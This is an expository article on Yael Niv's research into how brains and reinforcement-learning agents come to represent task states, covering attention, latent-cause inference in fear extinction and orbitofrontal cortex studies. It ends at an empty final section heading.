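# Yael Niv on how brains and machines learn task-state representations

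## Why does learning from reward depend on choosing the right states?

Yael Niv is a neuroscientist and psychologist at Princeton University who studies how people and animals learn from reward. Since about 2010 she has argued that the hardest part is deciding which situations to treat as the same, which comes before working out what each situation is worth.

Niv's argument uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent, living or artificial, can improve its behavior using only rewards and punishments. The encyclopedia entry *Reinforcement Learning* (Collins, 2024) traces the theory to both psychology and mathematics. Psychologists have trained animals with rewards and punishments since the late nineteenth century, and mathematicians have developed algorithms for artificial agents since the 1950s. The two fields became connected in the 1990s, when recordings from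 monkeys suggested that neurons releasing dopamine signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got, the same quantity that drives the algorithms.

### States, values and prediction errors

A state is a learner's internal label for its current situation in a task. For Pavlov's dog, it might be "bell ringing", and for a rat in a maze, it might be the rat's position. In each state, the learner takes an action, receives a reward (a number, which can be zero or negative) and moves to the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of an action in a state is the total future reward the learner expects after taking it. Policies usually leave some room for exploration. For example, someone might eat at a favorite restaurant nine evenings out of ten and try somewhere new on the tenth, giving up a little pleasure for the chance of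 finding a better place.

Model-free learning means learning values directly from experience. In its simplest form it needs one line:

$$Q(a,s) \leftarrow Q(a,s) + \alpha\,[\,r - Q(a,s)\,]$$

Here Q(a,s) is the current estimate of what action a is worth in state s, and r is the reward just received. The bracket is the prediction error, and the learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that error added to the estimate. With α at 0.1 and a starting estimate of 0, a reward of 10 raises the estimate to 1. If the next reward is −100, the error is −101 and the estimate drops to −9.1. Over many tries, the estimate ends up fluctuating around the average reward for that action in that state.

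Wilson, Takahashi and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex as a Cognitive Map of Task Space*, used this version for laboratory tasks in which every trial consists of a single state. When one state leads to another, the usual rule also adds the value of the next state to r, so a distant reward gradually raises the value of the steps that led to it. In model-based learning, the learner instead finds out which states follow which actions and where the rewards are, then computes values by mental simulation.

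Neither method specifies where the state label s comes from. Experiences with the same label correct the same estimate, and in the simple rule above they don't affect the estimate for any other label. The choice of labels therefore determines which experiences the learner can use to improve each estimate.

### One street corner, three sets of states

Niv (2019), in *Learning task-state representations*, illustrates this with a pedestrian on the south side of a street who wants to go home. Suppose the pedestrian has a single state for the place, "south sidewalk". Going leads across the street and home with probability 0.6, for a reward of 10. With probability 0.4 a car hits the pedestrian, and the hospital counts as −100. Going is then worth

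0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34.

Waiting carries no penalty and leads back to the same state, so its value is 0, and the best available policy is to wait on the curb forever.

The state can be split in two according to whether a car is coming. When no car is coming, crossing is safe, so going is worth 10. When a car is coming, the chance of getting across falls to 0.2, so going is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 100 = −78. A learner with these two states waits when a car is coming, goes when the road is clear, and gets home.

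Both descriptions fit the same street. If a car is present half the time, the overall chance of getting across is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the average worth of going is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 78 = −34. The pedestrian with one state estimates this average correctly, and more experience would only make the estimate more precise. But it averages over two situations that require opposite actions. A milder penalty would not solve the problem. If the penalty for being hit were only 10, going would be worth 2 on average, so the same pedestrian would step out every time and be hit on 40% of crossings.

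Niv then shows that the same corner needs different states when the task changes. The pedestrian now wants to take a taxi to work. Oncoming traffic in general no longer matters, so the two sidewalk states can merge again, but the learner needs a separate state for "taxi approaching" because hailing works only in that state. The learner has to notice a car's color and roof light, which a person crossing the street should ignore.

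### Why not represent everything?

A learner that recorded every detail would never confuse two situations that differ. It would also hardly ever meet the same situation twice. The mathematician Richard Bellman's name for this trouble is the curse of dimensionality: the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features that define them. In *Value signals guide abstraction during learning*, a 2021 study of human learners, three two-valued features make eight states and two make four. Ten such features make 1,024, and thirty make more than a billion. (Niv's article puts the exponential between learning time and the number of states. Strictly it lies between states and features; a learner that keeps a separate entry for each state then needs enough visits to fill them all.)

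Jones and Cañas (2010), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Models of Representation Learning*, measured the effect in simulations. Their agent searched for a goal region in a grid with seven positions along each dimension, and only one dimension mattered for choosing a direction. The grid has 343 states with three dimensions and 5,764,801 with eight, but seven states are enough in both cases. An agent that learned to concentrate on the useful dimension did better than one that generalized equally along all of them, and its advantage grew quickly as they added dimensions. They left a third agent, which had a separate entry for every state, off the graph because it performed so badly.

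Researchers mostly avoid the explosion by choosing the states themselves. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s, relied on configurations of pieces that expert players had suggested. Psychologists similarly pick a few stimuli with obvious features, so that they can assume they know how their subjects represent them. Jones and Cañas, who give both examples, object that a model built this way starts after the hardest part is done. Wilson and colleagues complain that in most models the animal "magically knows" the right states, and *Surprise-minimization as a solution to the structural credit assignment problem* still describes the assumption as common in 2024. The main exception Niv discussed in 2019 was deep learning, in which networks learn their own features, though she thought it needed far too many trials to explain human learning.

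An agent without a designer to define its states has to find them itself, and rewards give it only indirect feedback on whether it has chosen the right ones. A pedestrian hit by a car learns that crossing turned out badly, but the −100 could come from bad luck on a street that really is a 60–40 gamble, or from a state that lumps together moments when a car is coming and moments when none is. The learner can't tell which from one accident. It has to look for a pattern over many crossings, and it can only see the pattern if it has already kept track of whether a car was coming.

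### What counts as a good representation

For Niv, a good representation includes every feature that affects whether the learner's actions lead to reward or punishment in the task at hand, and leaves out everything else. For a pedestrian crossing the street, it includes the speed and distance of the nearest car, but not its color or the shops opposite. It can also include things the pedestrian cannot see at that moment, such as a foot injury from the day before that forces them to walk slowly.

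This is a good description of where learning should end up, but it doesn't explain how to get there. A learner facing a new task does not know the causes, and finding them is much of the job. Niv suggests that the learner might use predictability as a sign, since outcomes should be more predictable under a better representation, but she says this still needs testing. In the street example, with one sidewalk state, the outcome of going has an entropy, the standard measure of unpredictability, of 0.97 bits. With two states, the average falls to 0.36 bits. The learner also needs a way to limit splitting, because extra distinctions never make outcomes less predictable on average, and after only a handful of crossings even the color of the cars may seem to help by chance.

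Niv cites earlier research on how an agent can learn which states to distinguish. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Andrew McCallum studied robots whose sensors give the same reading in places that require different actions. Such a robot must use memory to tell these places, called hidden states, apart. *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory* (McCallum, 1993) describes a method that splits a state only when the split helps the agent predict reward. *Instance-Based Utile Distinctions for Reinforcement Learning with Hidden State* (McCallum, 1995) presents a faster algorithm that also builds only as much memory as the task requires.

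McCallum's test for what belongs in a state is based on prediction, while Niv's criterion is based on causes, so they can give different answers. For example, the sound of an engine around a bend predicts danger but doesn't injure anyone. McCallum's agent could split its state based on the sound. Under Niv's criterion, the state includes the unseen car, and the sound is evidence that the car is there.

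McCallum also wrote in *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning* that "experience attributed to the wrong state turns to garbage and is wasted". He instead stored raw experiences and regrouped them later. On a simulated spaceship-docking task, his program found a good but not quite optimal policy in under 1,000 steps, while an earlier method took almost 8,000.

Niv first described the problem in Gershman and Niv (2010), *Learning latent structure*. They pointed out that both model-free and model-based algorithms start with a given list of states and actions, and proposed that the brain infers this list by keeping the variables that have a causal relationship to reward. Jones and Cañas wrote in the same year that representation is often "where the real challenge" lies. Niv made her strongest claim in *Learning State Representations*, the abstract of her talk at the machine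 learning conference NIPS in December 2017. She wrote that deciding on "the boundaries of similarity between experiences" is the hardest part of learning, harder than assigning values or learning policies. Abel (2017), in *NIPS 2017 Notes*, recorded her advice to AI researchers to use abstraction to turn complex tasks into easy ones. The 2019 article qualifies the claim with "arguably" and connects it to a decade of experiments on attention, on the hidden causes people infer behind their experiences, and on the orbitofrontal cortex, the brain area she thinks holds the learned states.

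### Is it really the hardest part?

The main evidence for the claim is how fast animals learn. Gershman and Niv note that the basic algorithms need thousands of trials to learn what animals learn in tens or hundreds, and a compact set of states would close much of that gap. Better exploration or knowledge carried over from earlier tasks could also help close it. Practical experience with machines supports the claim too. In *On Learning with Imperfect Representations*, Kalyanakrishnan and Stone (2011) surveyed real-world applications and found that a table with one entry per state seldom works, and that distinct states that look alike cause problems in several tasks. Their survey shows that representation is a real and common difficulty, but not that it matters more than the others.

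In some tasks, the main obstacle is exploration rather than the choice of states. For example, a corridor might have twenty rooms, each with two doors, one leading onward and the other to a dead end that sends the learner back to the start. The only reward is at the far end. Each room is its own state, and the learner always knows which room it is in, so the states are perfect. A learner that picks doors at random needs about a million attempts, on average, to reach the reward once. With the same states, a learner that remembers dead ends and avoids them needs at most twenty-one.

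Abel's conference notes describe a simplified version of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in which standard agents explored only a few rooms. An agent explored all of them after its designers gave it a function that grouped the game's situations into abstract states. Better states solved what looked like an exploration problem, which supports Niv's view. But because people wrote the function, the result shows that good states help without showing how hard they are to learn.

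A good representation does not guarantee easy learning. In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) gave a learner features whose weighted sum approximates the value of every action under every policy. They proved that the learner may still need a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of steps in the task. Small errors in the approximation are enough to cause this, even if the learner already knows exactly where each action leads and has only the rewards to discover. The theorem is a weaker objection to Niv's ideal of a short list of exactly the right states because, as Du and colleagues acknowledge, earlier work had shown that tasks with few hidden states avoid this exponential growth.

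Not every task has a short list of relevant features, however. In chess, the state is essentially the position on the board, which the rules give the player, and nearly every piece can affect the result. Niv's criterion therefore rules out little, and the hard part is learning which positions are good. A defender of Niv's view could answer that strong players group positions by kind, and that this grouping is representation learning too. That may well be true, but if all generalization between states counts as representation, then in large tasks learning values and learning representations are no longer separate jobs, and it makes little sense to ask which is harder.

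The claim is easier to test on one task at a time. An experimenter can tell some learners which features matter, leave others to find out, and compare how many trials each group needs. Most experiments have tested only the first group. Dezfouli and Balleine (2019), in *Learning the structure of the world*, observe that earlier studies typically gave subjects the states in advance, through instruction or pre-training. They gave rats no such help in a task with several stages, and early in training the rats behaved as if the task had only one stage, treating each outcome as the result of their latest action.

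## How do people and animals work out which situations belong together?

Niv's answer combines selective attention with latent-cause inference. Through selective attention, the learner ignores visible features that don't matter, such as the color of a car. Through latent-cause inference, it adds information it can't observe by guessing that a group of similar experiences share an unseen source, the latent cause. It then treats each group as a state. Niv's lab has studied attention mostly in people playing games for points, and latent causes mostly in rats losing and regaining fears.

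### Learning what to ignore

Niv and her colleagues designed the Dimensions Task to study attention. On each trial, a person chooses one of three pictures. The pictures vary on three dimensions, such as color, shape and texture, and each dimension has three features, such as red, yellow and green. The computer reshuffles the features among the pictures on every trial. Only one dimension matters in each game, and the experimenters tell participants this but not which dimension it is. One feature of that dimension is the target. Choosing the picture that has it brings a reward 75% of the time, and choosing either of the others brings one 25% of the time. Each game has a new target and lasts about 30 trials, and the experimenters announce when a new game starts.

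A game is much too short for a person to learn a separate value for each of the 27 possible pictures. A perfect statistician would instead track the probability that each of the nine features is the target. After one rewarded choice, that probability would be 0.2 for each of the three chosen features and about 0.07 for each of the other six.

*Learning How to Learn* (Jaskir, 2017) describes the model that best fitted people's choices in *Reinforcement Learning in Multidimensional Environments Relies on Attention Mechanisms* (Niv, Daniel and colleagues, 2015). The model keeps one value for each feature and adds up the values of a picture's three features to get the value of the picture. After each outcome, it applies the same correction to the three features of the chosen picture, and the values of the other six decay toward zero. The decay works a little like attention, because a feature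 keeps its value only if the person keeps choosing it. Brain imaging in the 2015 study suggested that a network of frontal and parietal areas, already known for controlling attention, selects the relevant dimension.

Leong, Radulescu and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Interaction between Reinforcement Learning and Attention in Multidimensional Environments*, put attention into the model directly:

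$$V=\sum_d \phi_d\,v_d \qquad\qquad v_d \leftarrow v_d+\alpha\,\phi_d\,[\,r-V\,]$$

Here v_d is the value of the chosen picture's feature on dimension d, and φ_d is the share of attention on that dimension. The three shares add up to 1. As before, α is the learning rate and r is the reward. Attention therefore affects both how the person values a picture and how they learn from the outcome.

Suppose someone chooses a red, striped square and gets a reward of 1. All values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and attention is 0.8 on color and 0.1 each on shape and pattern. The value of red rises by 0.08, and the values of square and striped rise by 0.01 each. With equal attention, each would rise by 0.033.

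The difference matters on the next trial if one picture is red and another is a striped square of a different color. With attention on color, the red picture has a value of 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064 and the striped square 0.002. With equal attention, the values are 0.011 and 0.022 respectively, so the learner prefers the striped square, which shares two features with the picture rewarded earlier. Focusing on color gives the learner an advantage after one trial if color is the relevant dimension, but if texture is relevant, it makes the learner credit red for a reward that red did not cause.

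Leong and colleagues tested the model on 25 people in a brain scanner. Each picture combined a face, a landmark and a tool, so the researchers could estimate attention on every trial from where people looked and how strongly their brains responded to faces, landmarks and tools. Each game lasted 25 trials and counted as learned if the person chose the target on all of the last five. On average, people learned 11.3 of their 25 games.

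The researchers compared four models, in which attention affected choice, learning, both or neither. The model in which it affected both made the best predictions for 21 of the 25 people. That model also best matched value signals in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes, and prediction errors in the striatum, a deeper region that receives much of the brain's dopamine. The behavioral result held even in games that people never learned, so it doesn't just reflect people looking at an answer they had already found.

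It is less clear that attention caused the learning. Someone who has decided to follow the wrench will look at the tools, so gaze can predict choices without shaping what the person learns. Leong and colleagues partly addressed this by separating gaze before the choice from gaze during the feedback. A model that used the first for choice and the second for learning fitted slightly better. But the two measures were correlated, the feedback lasted only half a second, and the study measured attention without manipulating it.

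In an undergraduate thesis that Niv supervised, Jaskir used memory to study the question. She interrupted the game to ask people about the pictures they had just seen, and they were more likely to remember features to which the model gave a high value. She had to redesign the task first because some features attract attention without reward. In a small pilot, people remembered colors about 90% of the time.

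### Adding what isn't visible

Attention can't tell hidden states apart, so the learner has to infer something about the context. Gershman, Blei and Niv (2010), in *Context, Learning, and Extinction*, proposed a statistical rule for when to assign an event to a familiar cause and when to infer a new one:

$$P(\text{old cause } k)\propto N_k\times P(\text{event}\mid k) \qquad P(\text{new cause})\propto c\times P(\text{event}\mid\text{new})$$

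N_k is the number of past events the learner has assigned to cause k, and c is a constant. The rule favors causes that have already explained many events and causes that predict the present event well. A larger c makes the learner more likely to infer new causes.

For example, a rat has heard 20 tones, each followed by a shock, and now hears one without a shock. If c is 1 and the rat considers every shock probability from 0 to 1 equally likely for a new cause, the old cause gives a missing shock a probability of 1/22, while a new cause gives it 1/2. The old cause scores 20 × 1/22 = 0.91 and the new one 1 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the probability of a new cause is 0.5/1.41, or 0.35. If 5 of the 20 tones had come without a shock, the old cause would give a missing shock a probability of 6/22, and the probability of a new cause would be only 0.08.

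The same calculation can include other features. If the first shock-free tone also comes in an unfamiliar box, and the rat initially considers three boxes equally likely, the probability of a new cause rises from 0.35 to 0.81.

### Why extinguished fear returns

Rats freeze when they are afraid. In extinction, an experimenter repeatedly plays a tone that used to come before a shock, but no longer gives the shock, until the rat stops freezing. The fear often returns. It can come back after a delay (spontaneous recovery), after a reminder shock (reinstatement) or when the rat leaves the box where extinction took place (renewal).

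The simple learning rule, which stores one value for the tone, can't explain this. With a learning rate of 0.1, twenty shock-free trials would cut the value to 12% of its starting level, and moving the rat to another box would not restore it. But if the rat assigns the shock-free trials to a new cause, the old association survives, and anything that makes the old cause seem active again will bring back the fear.

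Gershman, Blei and Niv simulated 20 trials of tone and shock in one box and 50 shock-free trials in another. In the simulation, fear returned in the first box and in an unfamiliar third box, but not in the second, which matches 1979 experiments on rats. Rats younger than about 22 days don't show this return of fear, called renewal, and the simulation reproduced this when the researchers set c to zero, so that the learner could never infer a new cause.

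The model built on earlier work by Redish and colleagues (2007), in which a run of disappointing outcomes leads to a new state. Gershman, Blei and Niv pointed out that new states also seem to form without disappointment. For example, rats that have often heard a tone without a shock are slower to learn that it now predicts one, but the delay is much smaller if the shocks start in a different box.

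A weakness of the 2010 model is that it predicts no renewal if conditioning, extinction and testing take place in the same box. As shock-free trials accumulate there, the old cause begins to predict them too, and the model assigns most of them to it. But rats' fear does return in the same box, after a delay or a reminder shock. Gershman and Niv drew on the psychologist Mark Bouton's suggestion that animals treat time as part of the context, so that a test a month later counts as a different situation.

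Models without latent causes can also explain the return of fear. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* uses the older kind of error-correcting rule and simulates spontaneous recovery by letting the inhibition learned during extinction fade with time. The return of fear alone therefore doesn't show that animals infer latent causes.

### Can gradual change keep experiences together?

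If a sudden change leads the rat to infer a new cause, as the theory proposes, a gradual change should lead it to attribute all the trials to the old cause, so extinction should weaken the original fear. Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, tested this prediction with three groups of rats. All had three pairings of tone and shock, and the next day heard 24 more tones in the same box. The standard group got no more shocks. The gradual group got shocks on trials 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so that shocks became rarer. The reverse group also got five, but on trials 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so that shocks became more frequent before they stopped.

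In the first experiment, with 16 standard, 16 gradual and 15 reverse rats, the researchers tested fear again after 30 days. In the second, with 8 standard, 12 gradual and 12 reverse rats, they gave two reminder shocks the day after extinction and tested fear the next day. The table shows the average percentage of the tone's duration that rats spent freezing.

| Group | Experiment 1: end of extinction | Experiment 1: 30 days later | Experiment 2: end of extinction | Experiment 2: after reminder shocks |
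|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24 | 28 | 13 | 54 |
| Gradual | 30 | 22 | 26 | 32 |
| Reverse | 27 | 34 | 23 | 56 |

The result after the reminder shocks is more convincing, because the gradual group ended far below both other groups. After 30 days, the gaps between the groups were small, and much of the gradual group's advantage comes from its higher starting point. Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2021) reported in a *Corrigendum* that the gradual group's fear had risen by the day after extinction, while the standard group's had not. The main comparison still held after the correction.

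The difference between the gradual and reverse groups also shows a limit of the 2010 rule, which depends on how many events each cause has explained but not on their order. A learner that applied the rule exactly would end up with the same beliefs after both schedules, because both contain five shocks in 24 trials. The rats responded differently, so a full theory has to give weight to recent events or to the size of each successive surprise.

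The best later support comes from a separate laboratory. In *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024) made the shocks weaker instead of rarer, reducing them from 0.8 milliamps to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 over several days before stopping them. Across six experiments, 46 rats that had gradual extinction showed less spontaneous recovery than 47 that had standard extinction. Each group had only eight rats, though, and some of the separate comparisons were not significant. The order of the shocks again mattered. Weak shocks in a scrambled order did not protect rats against reinstatement, and going straight to the weakest shock did not protect them against spontaneous recovery.

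Two of the experiments added another change between conditioning and extinction, either a different box or a three-week delay. In both, fear recovered more after gradual extinction than after standard extinction. This loss of gradual extinction's benefit fits the general idea of latent causes, because the added change gives the rat an extra reason to infer a new cause. It does not fit the specific model that Kennedy and colleagues set out to test, in which a change of context does not create new states.

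Results in people are much weaker. Shiban, Wittmann and colleagues (2015), in *Gradual extinction reduces reinstatement*, tested 31 people with pictures of a spider and a scorpion and blasts of air. After gradual extinction, people startled less at the reinstatement test, but Wang, Luck and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of gradual extinction training on the renewal of electrodermal conditional responses*, point out that the groups already differed this way at the end of extinction. They also cite three experiments by Quintero and colleagues, with 107, 157 and 75 people, that found no benefit. Their own study used the rats' schedule with 108 people and was inconclusive, because fear never extinguished in the gradual and reverse groups. The participants may have noticed the pattern and kept waiting for the next shock. If so, people can treat a schedule that rats experience as a slow change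 as a pattern to work out, and the human studies may not have tested the theory.

### Grouping without fear

People also group events by similarity when nothing frightening is involved. Niv describes a task in which people quickly guessed the number of circles on a screen and then saw the true number. The circles were one color on some trials and another on the rest, but nobody told the participants that color mattered. In one condition the two colors averaged 65 and 35 circles, and in the other they averaged 65 and 55.

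When the averages were 65 and 35, people learned about each color separately, and their guesses for the first color stayed close to 65. When the averages were 65 and 55, their guesses for the same color moved toward 60, the average of all the trials. Mixing the colors in a fixed proportion can't explain this, because it would have distorted guesses more in the first condition, where the overall average was 50, fifteen circles below 65. People seem to have decided whether to use one state or two based on how different the counts were.

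In a related memory experiment, people saw a line that changed slightly from trial to trial, and in half the blocks one change was much larger than the rest. People remembered the early lines better in the blocks with the large change. Niv interprets this as the large change starting a new cluster, which protected the older memory from what came later. She applies the same interpretation to a meta-analysis in which people whose fear extinguished faster also showed more spontaneous recovery. They may have inferred a new cause sooner, leaving the original fear intact.

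### What redirects attention?

Attention and clustering depend on each other. Paying attention to speed makes a fast car and a slow car seem less alike, and ignoring color makes a red car and a blue car seem the same. How people group experiences therefore depends on what they have learned to attend to. In 2019, Niv identified a major gap in understanding this process. Her group had shown that attention and learning shape each other, but not how feedback on one trial determines where attention goes on the next.

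Leong and colleagues gave a partial answer. People paid the most attention to the dimension with the highest-valued feature on 61% of trials, and on 72% when their attention was most focused. They switched dimensions about eight times in a 25-trial game, more often when no dimension stood out in value. They were also more likely to switch if they had missed rewards in the last four trials, and the most recent misses had the largest effect. A model in which attention follows learned value predicted people's gaze better than one based on recent rewards, but its advantage was not significant when the researchers measured attention from brain activity alone.

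It makes sense to wait for several misses. If red is the target, choosing it goes unrewarded 25% of the time. If the target is a feature that isn't in the chosen picture, the choice goes unrewarded 75% of the time. One miss divides the odds in favor of red by three, and four in a row divide them by 81. But attention that follows value can also prolong a mistake. Even a wrong feature brings a reward on a quarter of trials, and a learner attending to it will credit it with most of that reward.

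Attending to high-value features may not be best in every phase of a trial. The psychologist Nicholas Mackintosh proposed that animals attend to whatever best predicts reward, while John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed that they attend to whatever they are most uncertain about. Experiments support both. One suggested way to reconcile them is for a learner to attend to good predictors when choosing and to uncertain features when learning from the outcome. Leong's data show a small advantage for separating the two phases, which is consistent with this idea, but the task was not a good test of it.

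Later work shows that learning about features is not enough. *A hierarchical reinforcement learning model explains individual differences in attentional set shifting* applied the 2015 feature model to a test in which new pictures appear partway through, and the dimension that matters either stays the same or changes. Many people find the change of dimension much harder, but the model made the same errors in both cases because it has no values for the new features and no memory of which dimension used to matter. People evidently carry that memory over, and a model that added attention to dimensions accounted for the differences between individuals.

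Researchers also disagree about whether attention shifts gradually or all at once. A learner might adjust its attention weights slightly after every outcome, or follow one rule at a time and drop it when it fails. *Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species* models both possibilities in rats. It uses a graded measure of attention based on head movements and an all-or-none measure based on the strategy each rat seems to be using. The all-or-none version reduces a four-dimensional task to the one dimension that the current strategy needs.

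The Dimensions Task makes such strategies unusually practical because people know from the start that exactly one dimension matters and are told when the target changes. Outside the laboratory, a learner also has to find out how many features matter and notice when the task has changed. Niv's open questions include how a learner could tell that its focus is too narrow and whether the brain can safely assume that only a few dimensions matter.

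## Does the orbitofrontal cortex keep track of the current state?

A learner with a good set of states still has to know which one it is in at each moment. When two states look identical, it can't tell them apart by its senses alone. Wilson and colleagues proposed in 2014 that the brain then relies on the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes. The effects of OFC damage had puzzled researchers for decades, because animals without an OFC can still learn, unlearn and even reverse what they have learned, but more slowly.

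According to the theory, the OFC combines what an animal perceives with its memories of recent stimuli, choices and rewards, and produces a label for the current state. Learning happens elsewhere, with the striatum storing values and midbrain dopamine neurons supplying prediction errors. Other areas may represent states too, but only the OFC can tell hidden states apart. Without an OFC, an animal keeps the same learning rule and applies it to the states it can perceive. It should therefore manage simple tasks and do worse as more of the states are hidden.

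The theory is mainly about the animal's current location on a cognitive map. Later accounts vary, and *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* says the OFC has been proposed to represent either the states or the transitions between them.

### Reversal learning with one state or two

In a 1969 experiment by Butter, monkeys moved a plaque on their left or right to find food. Only one side had food, and once a monkey chose that side on 90% of trials, the food switched sides. Monkeys with OFC damage learned the first side about as easily as the other monkeys, but they made more errors after the switches.

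Wilson and colleagues simulated both groups with the simple update rule and a learning rate of 0.03, and varied only the states between them. The intact model has two states. It is in state 1 when the last trial suggests food is on the right, because the model either went right and found food or went left and found none, and in state 2 when the last trial suggests food is on the left. The monkey can't see any difference between these states, so the lesioned model has one state for both.

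Suppose the food has been on the right long enough for choosing right to reach a value of 1, and then it moves to the left. In the lesioned model, each unrewarded choice of the right multiplies that value by 0.97, so halving it takes about 23 such choices (0.97²³ ≈ 0.5). Even then, with the amount of randomness used in the simulation, the model would go right about 82% of the time if it had learned nothing yet about the left. When the food moves back to the right, the model unlearns its new preference in the same slow way.

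In the intact model, one unrewarded choice of the right leads to state 2, where the high value of going right doesn't apply. The first time this happens, the model has to learn from scratch that going left is rewarded. But it keeps its preference for the right in state 1. When the food returns to the right, one unrewarded choice of the left puts the model back in state 1, where it can use the old preference immediately.

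In delayed alternation, the reward is always on the option the animal did not choose last time. With a five-second delay between trials, intact monkeys reached about 90% correct, while monkeys with orbitofrontal lesions were still at chance after 2,000 trials. In another study, lesioned monkeys learned to alternate once the experimenters removed the delay, which suggests that they could still learn values but couldn't keep track of their last choice as part of the state.

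Wilson and colleagues built the two states into the intact model, so the simulation shows how much difference the right states make, but not how a monkey discovers that it needs to remember its last choice and outcome. The same approach predicts that animals without an OFC should show no spontaneous recovery after extinction, because they overwrite the original association.

### Dopamine neurons after OFC damage

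If the OFC supplies states to a learning system elsewhere, damage to it should change the prediction errors in that system in a specific way. Takahashi and colleagues tested this in 2011 by recording dopamine neurons in rats with OFC damage on one side of the brain. Because the damage was one-sided, these rats behaved like the controls, so differences in behavior could not easily explain differences in firing.

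On each trial, an odor indicated whether the rat would find a reward in the left well, the right well or either one. In the first block of trials, one well gave a drop of juice after half a second and the other made the rat wait longer. The wells swapped roles in the second block. In the third, both gave juice quickly, but one gave two drops and the other gave one. The wells swapped again in the fourth block, and no cue marked any of these changes.

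Wilson and colleagues analyzed recordings from 30 neurons in control rats, which had undergone sham surgery, and 50 neurons in rats with lesions. They separated the recordings by the kind of unexpected reward and compared firing in the first two trials of a block with firing in the last five. If a rat learned to expect the reward, firing should have fallen by the last five trials.

| Unexpected reward | Did the average over both wells improve? | Firing in controls | Firing in lesioned rats |
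|---|---|---|---|
| Early drop at the well that used to be slow (block 2) | No | Fell | No change |
| First drop of the big reward at the well that used to be slow (block 3) | Yes | Fell | Fell |
| Second drop of that reward (block 3) | Yes | Fell | Fell |
| Second drop at the well that used to give one (block 4) | No, as designed | Fell | Fell |

Wilson and colleagues' explanation assumes that the two wells feel much the same to a rat waiting with its nose in one, and that the rat tells them apart by remembering the odor and its choice. Without that memory, it learns one expectation for both wells. Swapping the fast well with the slow one doesn't change the average outcome, so the second block brings no new surprise. The third block improves the average, so surprise appears and then fades.

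These results don't fit a theory in which the OFC simply stores expected values for the dopamine system. Losing those values would leave every reward unpredicted, so firing would stay the same throughout a block, but it fell in three of the four cases. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus*, a 2024 study that revisits this experiment, reports that the researchers had started with the value hypothesis.

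The fourth row contradicts the lesioned model, which predicts no change there. Wilson and colleagues traced the mismatch to a third drop of juice. In the last block, the experimenters had sometimes added one to the big reward when a rat seemed to be losing interest. They hadn't recorded when, but there were signs of it in 13 of the 14 examples in which the neurons' responses to single drops stood out. A third drop raises the average, and the model matches the recordings once it is included. This explanation is plausible, but they added it after seeing the data. Repeating the experiment without the extra drop would test it, because the change in firing in block 4 should then disappear in lesioned rats.

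### Did the rats use the states their experimenters had in mind?

The explanation also assumes that healthy rats learn the structure the experimenters built into the task. In that structure, the right well gives the same reward whether the odor forces the rat to go right or leaves it free to choose. A rat that knew this could use rewards from forced trials to make better free choices.

Song, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Minimal cross-trial generalization in learning the representation of an odor-guided choice task*, tested whether 22 rats from three other experiments with the same task shared what they learned across odors. Rewards on forced trials did not measurably improve later free choices. A model with separate values for each odor predicted choices better than the designers' version in all but one rat, despite the animals' extensive training. In simulations, sharing what they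 learned across odors would have earned the rats only about 0.05 extra drops per trial.

The 2014 account of the dopamine recordings probably still holds, because a rat with separate states for each odor still distinguishes the left well from the right, the distinction the lesion should remove. The result is a bigger problem for the general practice of inferring an animal's states from the design of the experiment. Several different sets of states can produce nearly the same behavior, and an animal has little reason to find the simplest set if a more complicated one earns almost as much reward.

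### Reading the state from brain activity

Wilson and colleagues set two conditions for an area that encodes states. Its activity should represent all the variables that make up the current state, and it should leave out irrelevant ones. They cited earlier recordings from rats that fit the second condition. When the identity of an odor predicted reward, about 77% of OFC neurons responded selectively to particular odors. When reward depended on whether an odor differed from the previous one, only 15% did, while 63% distinguished matches from nonmatches.

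*Human Orbitofrontal Cortex Represents a Cognitive Map of State Space* (Schuck, Cai and colleagues, 2016) tested both conditions in people. Participants saw a face and a house superimposed and judged whether one of them was old or young. They kept judging the same category until its age changed, then switched to the other category on the next trial. To follow these rules, they had to know the current category and age and those on the previous trial. These four variables have two values each, which makes 16 states, and only the current age is visible.

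The researchers scanned 30 people and analyzed data from 27. They trained a program to identify the state from OFC activity patterns. It was right 12.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. When they replaced the previous trial's category and age with those from two trials back, which no longer mattered, accuracy fell to 8.1%. The program could detect each of the three hidden parts of the state, but not the visible current age or the irrelevant older information.

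People whose states could be decoded more accurately from orbitofrontal activity also made fewer errors (r = −0.58, though the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.84 almost to zero). Within individuals, decoding accuracy averaged 11% over the five trials before a mistake and 4.2% on the mistake itself. The theory predicts this if people err when they lose track of the state, but a lapse of attention could disrupt both the brain pattern and the answer.

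Participants received no reward on individual trials, although they knew that each correct answer earned a cent and that a low error rate earned a $5 bonus. Differences in reward between states are therefore unlikely to explain the patterns. The experimenters taught participants the rules beforehand, so the study concerns how the brain represents states a person already knows, not how it learns them.

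The location within OFC is less certain. A search of the whole brain, at a lenient statistical threshold, found all three hidden parts only in medial OFC, near the midline. In 2014, Wilson and colleagues had expected their theory to apply more to lateral OFC. Schuck and colleagues warn against reading much into this difference, because brain scanners lose more signal from the lateral part.

Zhou and colleagues (2019) recorded groups of OFC neurons in rats during a sequence of odors. The neurons' activity represented both value and task structure, and the researchers could separate the two. Song and colleagues cite the experiment as an example of complex task learning.

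### State or value?

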